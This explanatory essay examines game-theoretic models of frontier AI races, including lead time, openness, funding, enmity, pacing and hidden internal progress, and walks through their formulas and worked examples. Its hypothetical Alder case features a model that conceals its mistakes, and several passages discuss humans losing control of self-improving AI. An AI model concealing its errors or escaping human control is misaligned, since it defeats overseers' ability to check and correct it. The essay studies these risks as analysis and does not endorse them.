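# Strategic choices for AI development projects: lead time, openness, funding and racing

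## The choices an AI project faces

An organisation trying to build the most capable artificial intelligence must decide how hard to compete for a lead, what to disclose about its work, whose money and control to accept, and when to slow down. These choices are strategic in the economist's sense, because the organisation's best option depends on what its rivals do, and its decisions affect theirs.

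A project means an organisation, or part of one, that is trying to build the most capable AI systems. These are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data, and which by 2026 write software and carry out research as well as converse. The frontier is the set of the most capable systems that exist at a given time, whether or not they have been released. A project's lead is how far ahead of another project it is, usually measured in months. Competition becomes a race when arriving first is worth much more than arriving second and taking care slows a project down. Two bakeries on the same street compete without racing, because the second-best one still gets customers.

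### Who is competing

Five American companies do most of the work at the frontier of AI. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google makes Gemini. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes Muse. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on that index of any publicly available model. Raschka adds that the companies may have reached such scores earlier with private models.

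The main Chinese competitors are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and they are best known for releasing open weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them has the working model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the standard definition of open source. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models on Raschka's count, at a level Anthropic had reached about three months earlier.

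The division between closed American models and open Chinese ones has exceptions. Amazon releases open weights, and Meta and OpenAI have at times done so too. The field also extends beyond the United States and China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades leading companies on safety, includes the French company Mistral.

Governments also influence these choices. The US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. The Chinese companies answer to a different government, so no single regulator can slow down every company.

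An AI company can also help finance a rival by doing business with it. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

### One example, four decisions

In a hypothetical case, a project called Alder is four months ahead of another called Birch. Late in testing, Alder's engineers find that their new model sometimes conceals its mistakes, and they expect the repair to take three months. The repair is a safety cost, meaning time, money or performance that a project gives up to make its system safer. Alder can make the repair and still be ahead, but only by a month.

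Now suppose that Alder published its training method last year. It had a decent reason. Good researchers want to make a name for themselves and prefer employers who let them publish, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). But the published method saved Birch two months. Alder's lead is now two months, and the same repair would leave Alder a month behind.

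Secrecy would also have had drawbacks. Outside researchers who might have caught the fault early would never have seen the work. Birch, not knowing how close Alder was, might have assumed it was very close and skipped some of its own tests.

Alder paid for its computers by selling shares to investors who expect a product by the autumn. Some of them sit on its board, so a three-month delay is now partly their decision. If Alder had refused their money, it would be freer to wait, but it would have fewer computers and perhaps no lead over its rivals.

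Real projects have more choices than Alder. As Bostrom stresses, openness takes several forms. A project can be open about its science, code, data, safety methods, capabilities or goals, each to a different degree. The choice is awkward when the public and competitors want the same information. In 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic let METR publish its broad conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence to which METR had given the most weight. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's stated aim was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, but the removals leave outsiders to take a good deal on trust.

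Slowing down also comes in degrees. A pause stops the growth of capabilities, while pacing slows it so that safety work can keep up. The heads of several rival companies endorsed pacing in September 2026. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, explained its appeal that month in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. People in the industry tend to believe that someone will eventually build whatever can be built. On that view, an indefinite pause is impractical, and the most one can hope for is to slow development enough to get safeguards in place. The word "pacing" doesn't specify how much slowing would be enough.

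### Why both might hurry when neither wants to

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people who had no say in the decision and whom the decision-maker does not have to compensate, as with smoke from a factory. AI companies describe a much bigger one. Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Shareholders would suffer in such a catastrophe too, but they are a tiny part of humanity and would collect a far larger part of the profits if things go well. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore accept more risk than the rest of the world would choose.

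Rivals also harm each other, and the prisoner's dilemma shows how this can leave both worse off. In the story, the police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Alder and Birch can end up in the same position. In the table, higher numbers are better, and Alder's score comes first.

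| | Birch is careful | Birch hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder hurries** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch is careful, Alder scores 3 by being careful and 4 by hurrying. If Birch hurries, Alder scores 0 by being careful and 1 by hurrying. Alder does better by hurrying in both cases, and Birch faces the same payoffs. So both hurry and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had been careful.

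Both projects hurrying is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual care is not an equilibrium, because either project could gain a point by switching to hurry. Hurrying also creates an externality within the table, since Alder gains 1 point and Birch loses 3 whenever Alder switches from care to hurry. The public's losses, which the table does not include, would be additional.

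Martin thinks that the leading companies see themselves in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. The label may be slightly off, because assurance doesn't help in a true prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by hurrying even when it is certain that the others will be careful. The way out is to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty for hurrying or a contract that binds them all.

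But winning is worth less if haste may well bring disaster on the winner too. If each 4 in the table is changed to a 2 to reflect this, care becomes the best reply to care (3 against 2), while hurry remains the best reply to hurry (1 against 0). This game, which game theorists call an assurance game or stag hunt, has a good equilibrium in which both projects take care and a bad one in which both hurry. A believable assurance could be enough to move both projects to the good one. Which of the two games the companies are playing depends largely on how dangerous they think haste is for themselves, and they may disagree.

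Any two-by-two table is crude. Formal models of the race let care vary by degrees, and the real field has many more than two players. Bostrom argues that more competitors make the race more dangerous, because a large enough pool will probably contain at least one willing to proceed without adequate safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that each rival independently has a 10% chance of being that reckless. The chance that at least one is reckless is then 1 − 0.9² = 19% with two rivals and 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% with eight.

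### Control and politics

So far "disaster" has covered two problems that Bostrom separates. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people and institutions empowered by such systems use them for the common good. A dictator with a perfectly obedient AI has solved the control problem, but the political problem remains. A well-meaning charity whose system quietly pursues some other goal has failed to solve the control problem.

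The control problem and the political problem favour different choices. A lead over rivals helps with control because it gives a project time for safety work, some of which may be possible only once the rest of the system exists. Some safety measures may also make the system worse at its job. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which a project with close rivals could not use without falling behind. For the political problem, close rivals can seem helpful because they keep any one project from getting far enough ahead to dictate terms. Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, arguing that the best defence against misuse was to make AI available to as many people as possible.

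Bostrom accepts that close competition makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits, but he still counts losing the chance to pause, or to use slower but safer systems, as important harms. Much of the disagreement over whether careful companies should try to lead comes from different expectations about how hard AI will be to control. People who expect it to be hard want the leading project to have time to take precautions, while people who expect it to be easy worry more about who is leading and what they intend to do once they have won.

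Projects try to address the second worry partly through ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. The law requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the directors, but the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the arrangement protects the company's purpose from outside investors but gives the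 public less protection from the founders.

### When AI builds AI

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for the end point, a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote that nobody had reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. It also reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as their 2021–2025 average. By September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

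When AI speeds up AI research, the same lead in time can become a larger lead in capability. People often imagine the leader accelerating out of reach, but at least at first, the lead in months need not grow. Suppose that capability, on some agreed scale, doubles every twelve months for both Alder and Birch, and that Alder is four months ahead. Alder's system is then 2^(4/12), or about 1.26, times as capable as Birch's. Now suppose that AI systems that do research cut the doubling time to two months for any project that has them. Alder gets them first, and Birch reaches the same point four months later. The lead is still four months, but Alder's system is by then 2^(4/2) = 4 times as capable as Birch's.

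The gap in months could widen too, if Alder keeps its best system for its own researchers and sells Birch's engineers a weaker one. It could also shrink if Birch copies what Alder has shown to be possible or buys more computers. And a shortage of computing power for experiments may limit the speed-up in research. Anthropic's own forecast includes the condition "given enough compute".

Companies that expect the speed-up can change their behaviour before it arrives. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centres on "closing the loop" in this way, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A company that believes this has a strong reason to hurry just when, by Anthropic's own account, the risk of humans losing control of AI may rise.

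Martin puts that risk more strongly. He argues that once models are more capable than the people who design and train them, people have by definition lost the ability to impose their will on them. But people can control others who are more capable than they are. Hospital managers direct surgeons whose work they could not do, and clients sack lawyers who know far more law than they do. They can do this because other surgeons and lawyers will check the work, and because the work happens at human speed. The makers of an AI system that designs its own successor in a few weeks might have neither advantage.

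## A model of the race: why competitors cut safety

In the table, Alder and Birch had only two choices, care or hurry. A real project can also take slightly less care than its rival, and the rival can respond by taking slightly less again. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) treated safety as a continuous scale and calculated how low competing teams would go. Much of the later mathematical work on AI races extends or challenges their model.

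### How the model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which covers talent, money and anything else that would help it build the AI quickly if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ (mu) equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

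After that, only the winner's safety level matters. With probability s the winner's AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that hits every team. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much the team loses when a rival succeeds instead. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

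The value of µ determines how far a team can make up for a lack of skill by giving up safety. Giving up all safety adds exactly 1 to a team's score. If µ = 1, that is enough to bring the weakest possible team level with the strongest, but if µ = 10, it closes only a tenth of the gap. A high µ therefore describes a technology in which skill decides the race.

### How much safety survives

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know.

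In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose that all n teams have chosen the same safety level s, so that each wins with probability 1/n, and that one team considers lowering its own level by a tiny amount, ε.

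The cut raises its score by ε, which changes the result only if the best rival was ahead by less than that. The chance of this is about ε/µ, whatever the number of teams. Overtaking is worth es to the team, because winning gives it s on average and letting an equally safe rival win gives it (1 − e)s. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting while the gain exceeds the loss, and stop when the two are equal:

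es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If µ/(en) comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety, because s can't go any higher.

Now let each team know its own capability, x, but nobody else's. The same balancing of gain and loss gives

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1. Weak teams cut the most. A weak team will probably lose, and the danger it adds matters only if it wins, so recklessness costs it little. That puts pressure on the teams above it. With two teams and e = 1, the formula becomes s(x) = x/2, which leaves each team with a score of x/2 as well. The scores occupy only half the range that the capabilities do, so a given cut in safety overtakes twice as many potential rivals.

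When all capabilities are public, the gap between the top two teams, Δ (delta), settles the matter. Say that Alder leads Birch by 0.25 and that e = 0.5. To overtake, Birch must set its safety more than 0.25 below Alder's. If Alder chooses s = 0.5, Birch can win with a safety level just under 0.25, for a payoff just under 0.25, or it can accept defeat and get half of 0.5, which is also 0.25. It has nothing to gain by overtaking. If Alder chose any higher level, Birch would gain. In general Birch is indifferent when s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives

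s = Δ/e

for the leader, with the same ceiling of 1. A leader with a rival right behind it has almost no room for safety, however capable the two of them are.

In all three situations the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions, so cutting safety only adds danger. With two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 and no information, each team chooses s = 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 1/4, which is a 1/2 chance of winning times a 1/2 chance of avoiding disaster. If both had taken full precautions, each would have had an expected payoff of 1/2.

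### What raises and lowers the risk

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. With no information about capabilities, each team chooses s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, and the risk of disaster is zero. When each team knows only its own capability, s = x/2. The more capable team has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals the capability gap, up to a maximum of 1. The gap averages 2/3, but with that cap the leader's safety averages 7/12, so the risk is 5/12.

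The table gives this case first and then varies the numbers, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | µ | Risk, no information | Risk, own capability known | Risk, all capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
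| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Lowering µ from 2 to 1 makes recklessness more effective, which raises the risk in every column. Teams knowingly accept these enormous risks because at e = 1 a team that loses the race gets nothing whether or not the world survives.

Increasing the number of teams from two to five at µ = 2 also raises the risk in every column. With no information, each team wins one time in five instead of one time in two, so its own carelessness hurts it less often, while a cut in safety improves its chance of winning by as much as before. With public information, adding teams narrows the average gap between the best two, which is µ/(n + 1). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a quite different model and also finds that each company races harder when there are more of them.

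The last two rows are the exception. At µ = 10, when each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely with each added team. Welcoming more competitors on this basis would be rash, because the effect depends on no team learning the others' capabilities. When capabilities are public, going from two teams to five more than doubles the risk.

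### What enmity measures

Enmity can be high without hatred. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives two reasons why it might be high. The competitors may already be bitter rivals, or losing may leave a competitor very vulnerable. The paper suggests that the United States would not have taken the risks it took to build the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter rivals would probably not take great risks to build the next fighter jet first, because coming second would do them little harm.

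Enmity is the difference in value between winning and a safe loss, divided by the difference in value between winning and disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) say that their model, unlike that of Armstrong and colleagues, allows a disaster to be worse than victory is good. There, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a disaster −C, so enmity is W/(1 + C). If losing wipes out the whole prize (W = 1) and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (C = 9), enmity is 0.1. The original model therefore already covers such disasters, as cases of low enmity. The more important change is probably that Roussel and colleagues give each state only two options, pausing or racing.

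People who take extinction seriously should therefore have low enmity, unless they think defeat would be nearly as bad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats defeat and extinction as equally bad in its model but calls this unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could still come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the race model, with two teams, µ = 1 and no information, enmity above about 0.56 produces a risk above 10%.

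Lower enmity reduces the risk, but sometimes by less than one would hope. When teams know only their own capabilities, an enmity of 0.1 still gives a risk of 39%, and the risk approaches 33% as enmity falls toward zero. This is because a very weak team can win only with almost no safety, and the slightest enmity tempts it to try. Even a somewhat more capable team that cares mainly about avoiding disaster must then cut its own safety to stop the weaker, more careless team from winning.

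Sharing the prize can lower enmity. Bova and colleagues analyse a windfall clause, a promise by each company to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. Suppose that the winner must give half to causes that each team values at 60% as much as keeping the money. By their formula, an enmity of 1 then falls to an effective enmity of 0.625. With two teams, µ = 1 and no information, the risk drops from 50% to 20%. This works only if the teams believe that a company powerful enough to have won such a race will still pay.

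### Is it dangerous to know about rivals?

*Racing to the Precipice* says in its abstract that, surprisingly, danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The table supports part of this claim, since complete ignorance is never riskier than either kind of knowledge. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42% under public knowledge and 56% under private knowledge. Under their formulas, public knowledge is safer whenever e is below 1 and µ is no greater than e. With two teams and e = 0.5, private knowledge becomes safer only when µ exceeds about 1.67.

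Public knowledge lowers the risk when the leading team learns it is far ahead, because it can then take full precautions without losing the race, but raises the risk when that team learns it is barely ahead. When skill matters a lot, the second effect is larger. Under private knowledge, a high risk then requires every team to be weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ as µ grows. Under public knowledge, it requires only that the best two teams be close together, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ. This is why the table shows 1.3% for private knowledge and 9.7% for public knowledge at µ = 10.

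This could be an argument for secrecy, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep what they know secret where capability or enmity is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. In their model, "public" information reveals only how good a system is, not how to build it, so sharing it leaves capabilities unchanged. Publishing a method would also raise rivals' capabilities. In Gan's model, if every company published all its findings at once, none could get ahead and the contest would disappear.

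The claim also depends on the team with the best score always winning. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a team with a higher score is more likely to win but not certain to, and a quantity they call decisiveness, m, sets how much the score counts. At m = 0, each team is equally likely to win. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, they find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, a team that knows its rival is close gains too little from cutting safety to justify the extra danger. The threshold may not hold at other settings. At these settings, the original formulas, which leave nothing to luck, give a risk of about 49.5% under both kinds of knowledge. The direction of the result still matters for policy, because early in a technology's development, when nobody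 can tell which effort will pay off, revealing capabilities looks safer than hiding them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also look for these effects in history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Accurate public knowledge might have calmed that race. But news of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, sped up the American satellite programme. President Eisenhower had given the programme a low priority but revived it after the Soviet success became public, and the first American satellite followed within four months. The two cases show that information about a rival can change a country's pace in either direction. We can learn less from them about safety, because a failed satellite launch would not have destroyed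 both countries.

More recently, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observed in *Information in risky technology races* that leading AI companies regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, which they say defies the original model's predictions. That claim is too strong, because the model predicts less safety than the teams would jointly prefer, which in many cases is still a good deal. Spending on safety research is little evidence either way unless we know how much the same companies would have spent without rivals.

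### How far to trust it

The journal version of *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) makes its practical lessons conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models. Some of the model's simplifications are harmless, but others could reverse a conclusion.

The model has one winner and one finishing line. Writers in Lawfare argue that competition in AI has no finishing line, and that companies copy each other's advances so readily that racing ahead often speeds rivals up. If so, coming second is less bad, and enmity should be lower. But a race without an end also gives the losers time to cause a disaster of their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the loser's carelessness towards the risk. Suppose two teams have e = 1, µ = 1 and no information, and the winner's and loser's safety levels matter equally. When the higher score always wins, under their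 formula each team's safety falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the risk rises from 50% to 75%. Each team's precautions still slow it down as much as before, but they now control only half of the danger.

Each team in the model also chooses its safety level only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe how the equilibrium might come about in practice, with each team cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts. But teams that can observe these cuts can also see when others stop cutting. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that a model with a single choice can't address observation or coordination over time. In their other model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies adjust their speed continuously, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. This is a serious problem for using the original result to argue for secrecy.

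The assumption of equal enmity matters less than it seems to, at least when capabilities are public. Suppose Alder leads and is indifferent to who wins, while Birch is as hostile as the model allows. The formula s = Δ/e comes from working out when Birch would want to overtake, so e is Birch's enmity. If Alder wants to stay in front, it therefore can't be any more careful than a leader as hostile as Birch. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to use a risky technology before they know how to make it safe, and there too the effect of a close follower depends on enmity.

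A more troubling assumption is that each team knows exactly how safe its system is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about this. A team that underestimates the danger will cut safety more than it means to, which improves its chance of winning. The winner is therefore likely to be among the more overconfident teams, and the true risk will be higher than the formulas imply.

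In the model, every precaution slows a team down at a fixed rate. In reality, some precautions improve the product, since customers don't want a program that conceals its mistakes. If full precautions slowed a team by half a point instead of a whole one, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, that would cut the risk from 50% to 0% with no information and from 67% to 42% with public information. Research that reduces this slowdown would then be very valuable, even to people who could do nothing about the race itself. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that competitors may respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it.

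The model can't represent safety that nobody yet knows how to achieve. Its teams can have total safety at any moment by accepting a lower score, but real teams may have to discover the methods first, partly by studying the systems they have already built. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the consequences. If racing makes each generation of AI replace the last twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work, so they will have made less progress by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. A team in that position can't reach full safety by giving up its lead at the last moment, because the missing research takes time.

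## What changes when disaster is shared, progress is hidden and safety takes time

If safety depends on research that takes time, a project has to choose a date instead of a safety level, and waiting longer raises the chance that a rival finishes first. Several later models start from that choice. The two by Fudenberg and Koh also let companies observe and respond to each other, so it matters how much they can see.

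### Waiting for safety

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the chance that an AI is safe as

π = 1 − exp(−λτ),

where τ (tau) is the time spent on safety research before deployment and λ (lambda) is the speed at which that research pays off. Suppose that λ is 0.5 a year. After one year the chance of safety is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. After three years it is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. The first year adds 39 percentage points and the third only 14, and no amount of waiting brings the chance to 100%.

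Two players, which could be states or companies, each decide whether to deploy first. Deployment costs I. A safe AI is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. Tan expects S to be close to zero. An unsafe AI costs each player D, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the disaster would be.

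If S = 0, π = 0.5, I = 10 and D = 100, leading beats following once V passes 20, but deployment has positive expected value only once V passes 120. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". At V = 100, for example, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 50, so each would rather lead. Raising D to 1,000 extends the range from 20 to 1,020. With the original values, the region would close if the follower received about 45% of the prize.

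The algebra is right, but it compares leading only with following. The size of the disaster is therefore irrelevant only to a player who is sure that the rival is about to deploy anyway. If neither player deployed, neither would lose anything, and another year of research would raise π. At V = 100, both would prefer that. Tan leaves this possibility out because the model describes a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will continue. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, cooperation is stable if the loss from a misaligned AI would exceed the gain from moving first.

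It also starts to matter when a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. That belief adds D × (own π − rival's π) to the value of going first, and Tan calls this addition the saviour premium. If Alder puts its own chance of safety at 0.5 and Birch's at 0.4, the premium in the example is 10, which covers the cost of deployment. Alder would then deploy an AI with no commercial value just to keep Birch from deploying one. Because the premium grows with D, Alder hurries more when it fears disaster more. Birch may well also think its own AI is the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong. The premium is negative for a project that thinks its rival's AI is safer, which gives that project a reason to let the rival go first.

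### When slowing down removes the danger

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the progress that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises steadily at a fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold, but once it is above, a disaster may at any moment end both companies' profits for good. Each company's profits grow with its own progress at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β.

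As a made-up example, let α be 50% a year, β 40% a year, the discount rate 15% a year and g one half, and let the hazard be the same at any distance above the threshold. If both companies race, their profits grow at 50 − 40 = 10% a year. If both pace themselves along the threshold, their profits grow at half that rate, 5%. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth a year but exposes both companies to the hazard. If the hazard is below 5% a year, mutual pacing can't last, because either company would do better by racing.

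Now suppose that Birch will race whatever Alder does. If Alder is ahead and slows to the speed of the threshold, its own contribution to growth falls from 50% to 25%, while Birch's progress reduces Alder's profits as much as before. Alder loses 25 percentage points of growth by slowing, so it keeps racing unless the hazard is above 25% a year. In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

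Between the cutoffs, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. A developer may lose little by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until a racing rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races throughout. That 1.5% loss is enough to keep both developers racing. Above the upper cutoff, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does.

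The size of the hazard matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the leader controls it. By slowing down, the leader makes everyone safer for a time, whereas in Tan's model a player who holds back merely lets the rival impose the same risk. The two models therefore lead to different forecasts about a serious accident short of catastrophe. Tan predicts that it would not slow the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it would make mutual pacing possible, though not certain, if it raised both companies' estimate of the hazard from 3% to 10% a year.

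Faster safety progress helps too. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs in the example fall to 1% and 5%, because companies on the threshold give up much less growth. But in this model the threshold rises without anyone spending anything to raise it, which probably makes restraint look easier than it is. Pacing must also begin before the frontier is far above the threshold. After that, the leader prefers to keep racing, because it would lose too much growth and face too much danger while waiting for safety to catch up.

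### Hidden progress

AI companies use their best models internally before they release them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until it is deployed, rivals can't see the capability, and it creates neither profit nor danger. A company that secretly races throughout the lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone can respond. If the lag is six months and g is one half, the lead is three months of full-speed work.

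Applying their formulas to the same yearly figures gives the longest lag at which mutual pacing can survive.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag that allows mutual pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 6 months |
| 10% | 28 months |
| 15% | 5 years |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy does the most damage when companies think the danger only slightly outweighs the gains from racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a company's internal work, could shorten the lag. A model could cause a disaster from inside the company that built it, so their assumption that danger begins at deployment is doubtful. If danger begins earlier, secret racing would be somewhat less tempting, because companies would face the danger before they made the profits.

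*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of Fudenberg and Koh's two papers, is about a different kind of secret, which is whether a rival has stopped. Two companies advance at full speed until they stop for good. Only further development creates danger, so the danger ends when the last company stops, and both can keep profiting from what they have built. If each sees at once when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes past the point where further progress isn't worth the risk, even for a company whose rival has stopped. Suppose that Alder stops at that point. Birch sees this and stops too, because it would gain nothing by continuing alone. Alder can foresee Birch's response, so it has no reason to continue.

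When news of a stop arrives late, the company that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1. If these are yearly rates, two companies that keep racing have a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Endless racing is then sustainable only if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 7 years, which is still so long that slow news alone can hardly explain such a dangerous race.

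Distrust is a better explanation. Suppose Birch may be a company that never stops. Alder and Birch could both stop on an agreed date, or Alder could stop first and hope that Birch follows when it learns that Alder has stopped. If news travels faster, stopping first is safer. But cheating on the agreed date is also less risky, because a company can carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

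At the original figures, two companies that each give the other only an 8% chance of being willing to stop can still both stop on an agreed date if news of a stop takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive. If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first is worth the risk. Anywhere in between, both methods fail and every equilibrium is a race until disaster. Better monitoring shortens the delay, so it could make things worse before it made them better. This middle range disappears once each company gives the other more than about a 12% chance. By the same formulas, lowering the hazard from 1 to 0.6 raises that threshold to about 42%, so companies that see less danger need more trust in each other to stop.

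Emery-Xu and colleagues study a third kind of information, rivals' levels of capability. They find, contrary to the 2013 claim, that making this information public is safer when luck plays a substantial part in who wins. This is partly because a team that is well behind can see that cutting safety is unlikely to win it the race. If capabilities are private, the team doesn't learn this and keeps taking risks. Which case applies to AI depends on where progress comes from. If progress comes mostly from giving known methods more computing power, today's leader will probably stay ahead, and the 2013 warning applies more strongly. If it depends on finding new methods, and there are many places to look, luck matters more and openness about capabilities is safer.

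### Where the pressure to race comes from

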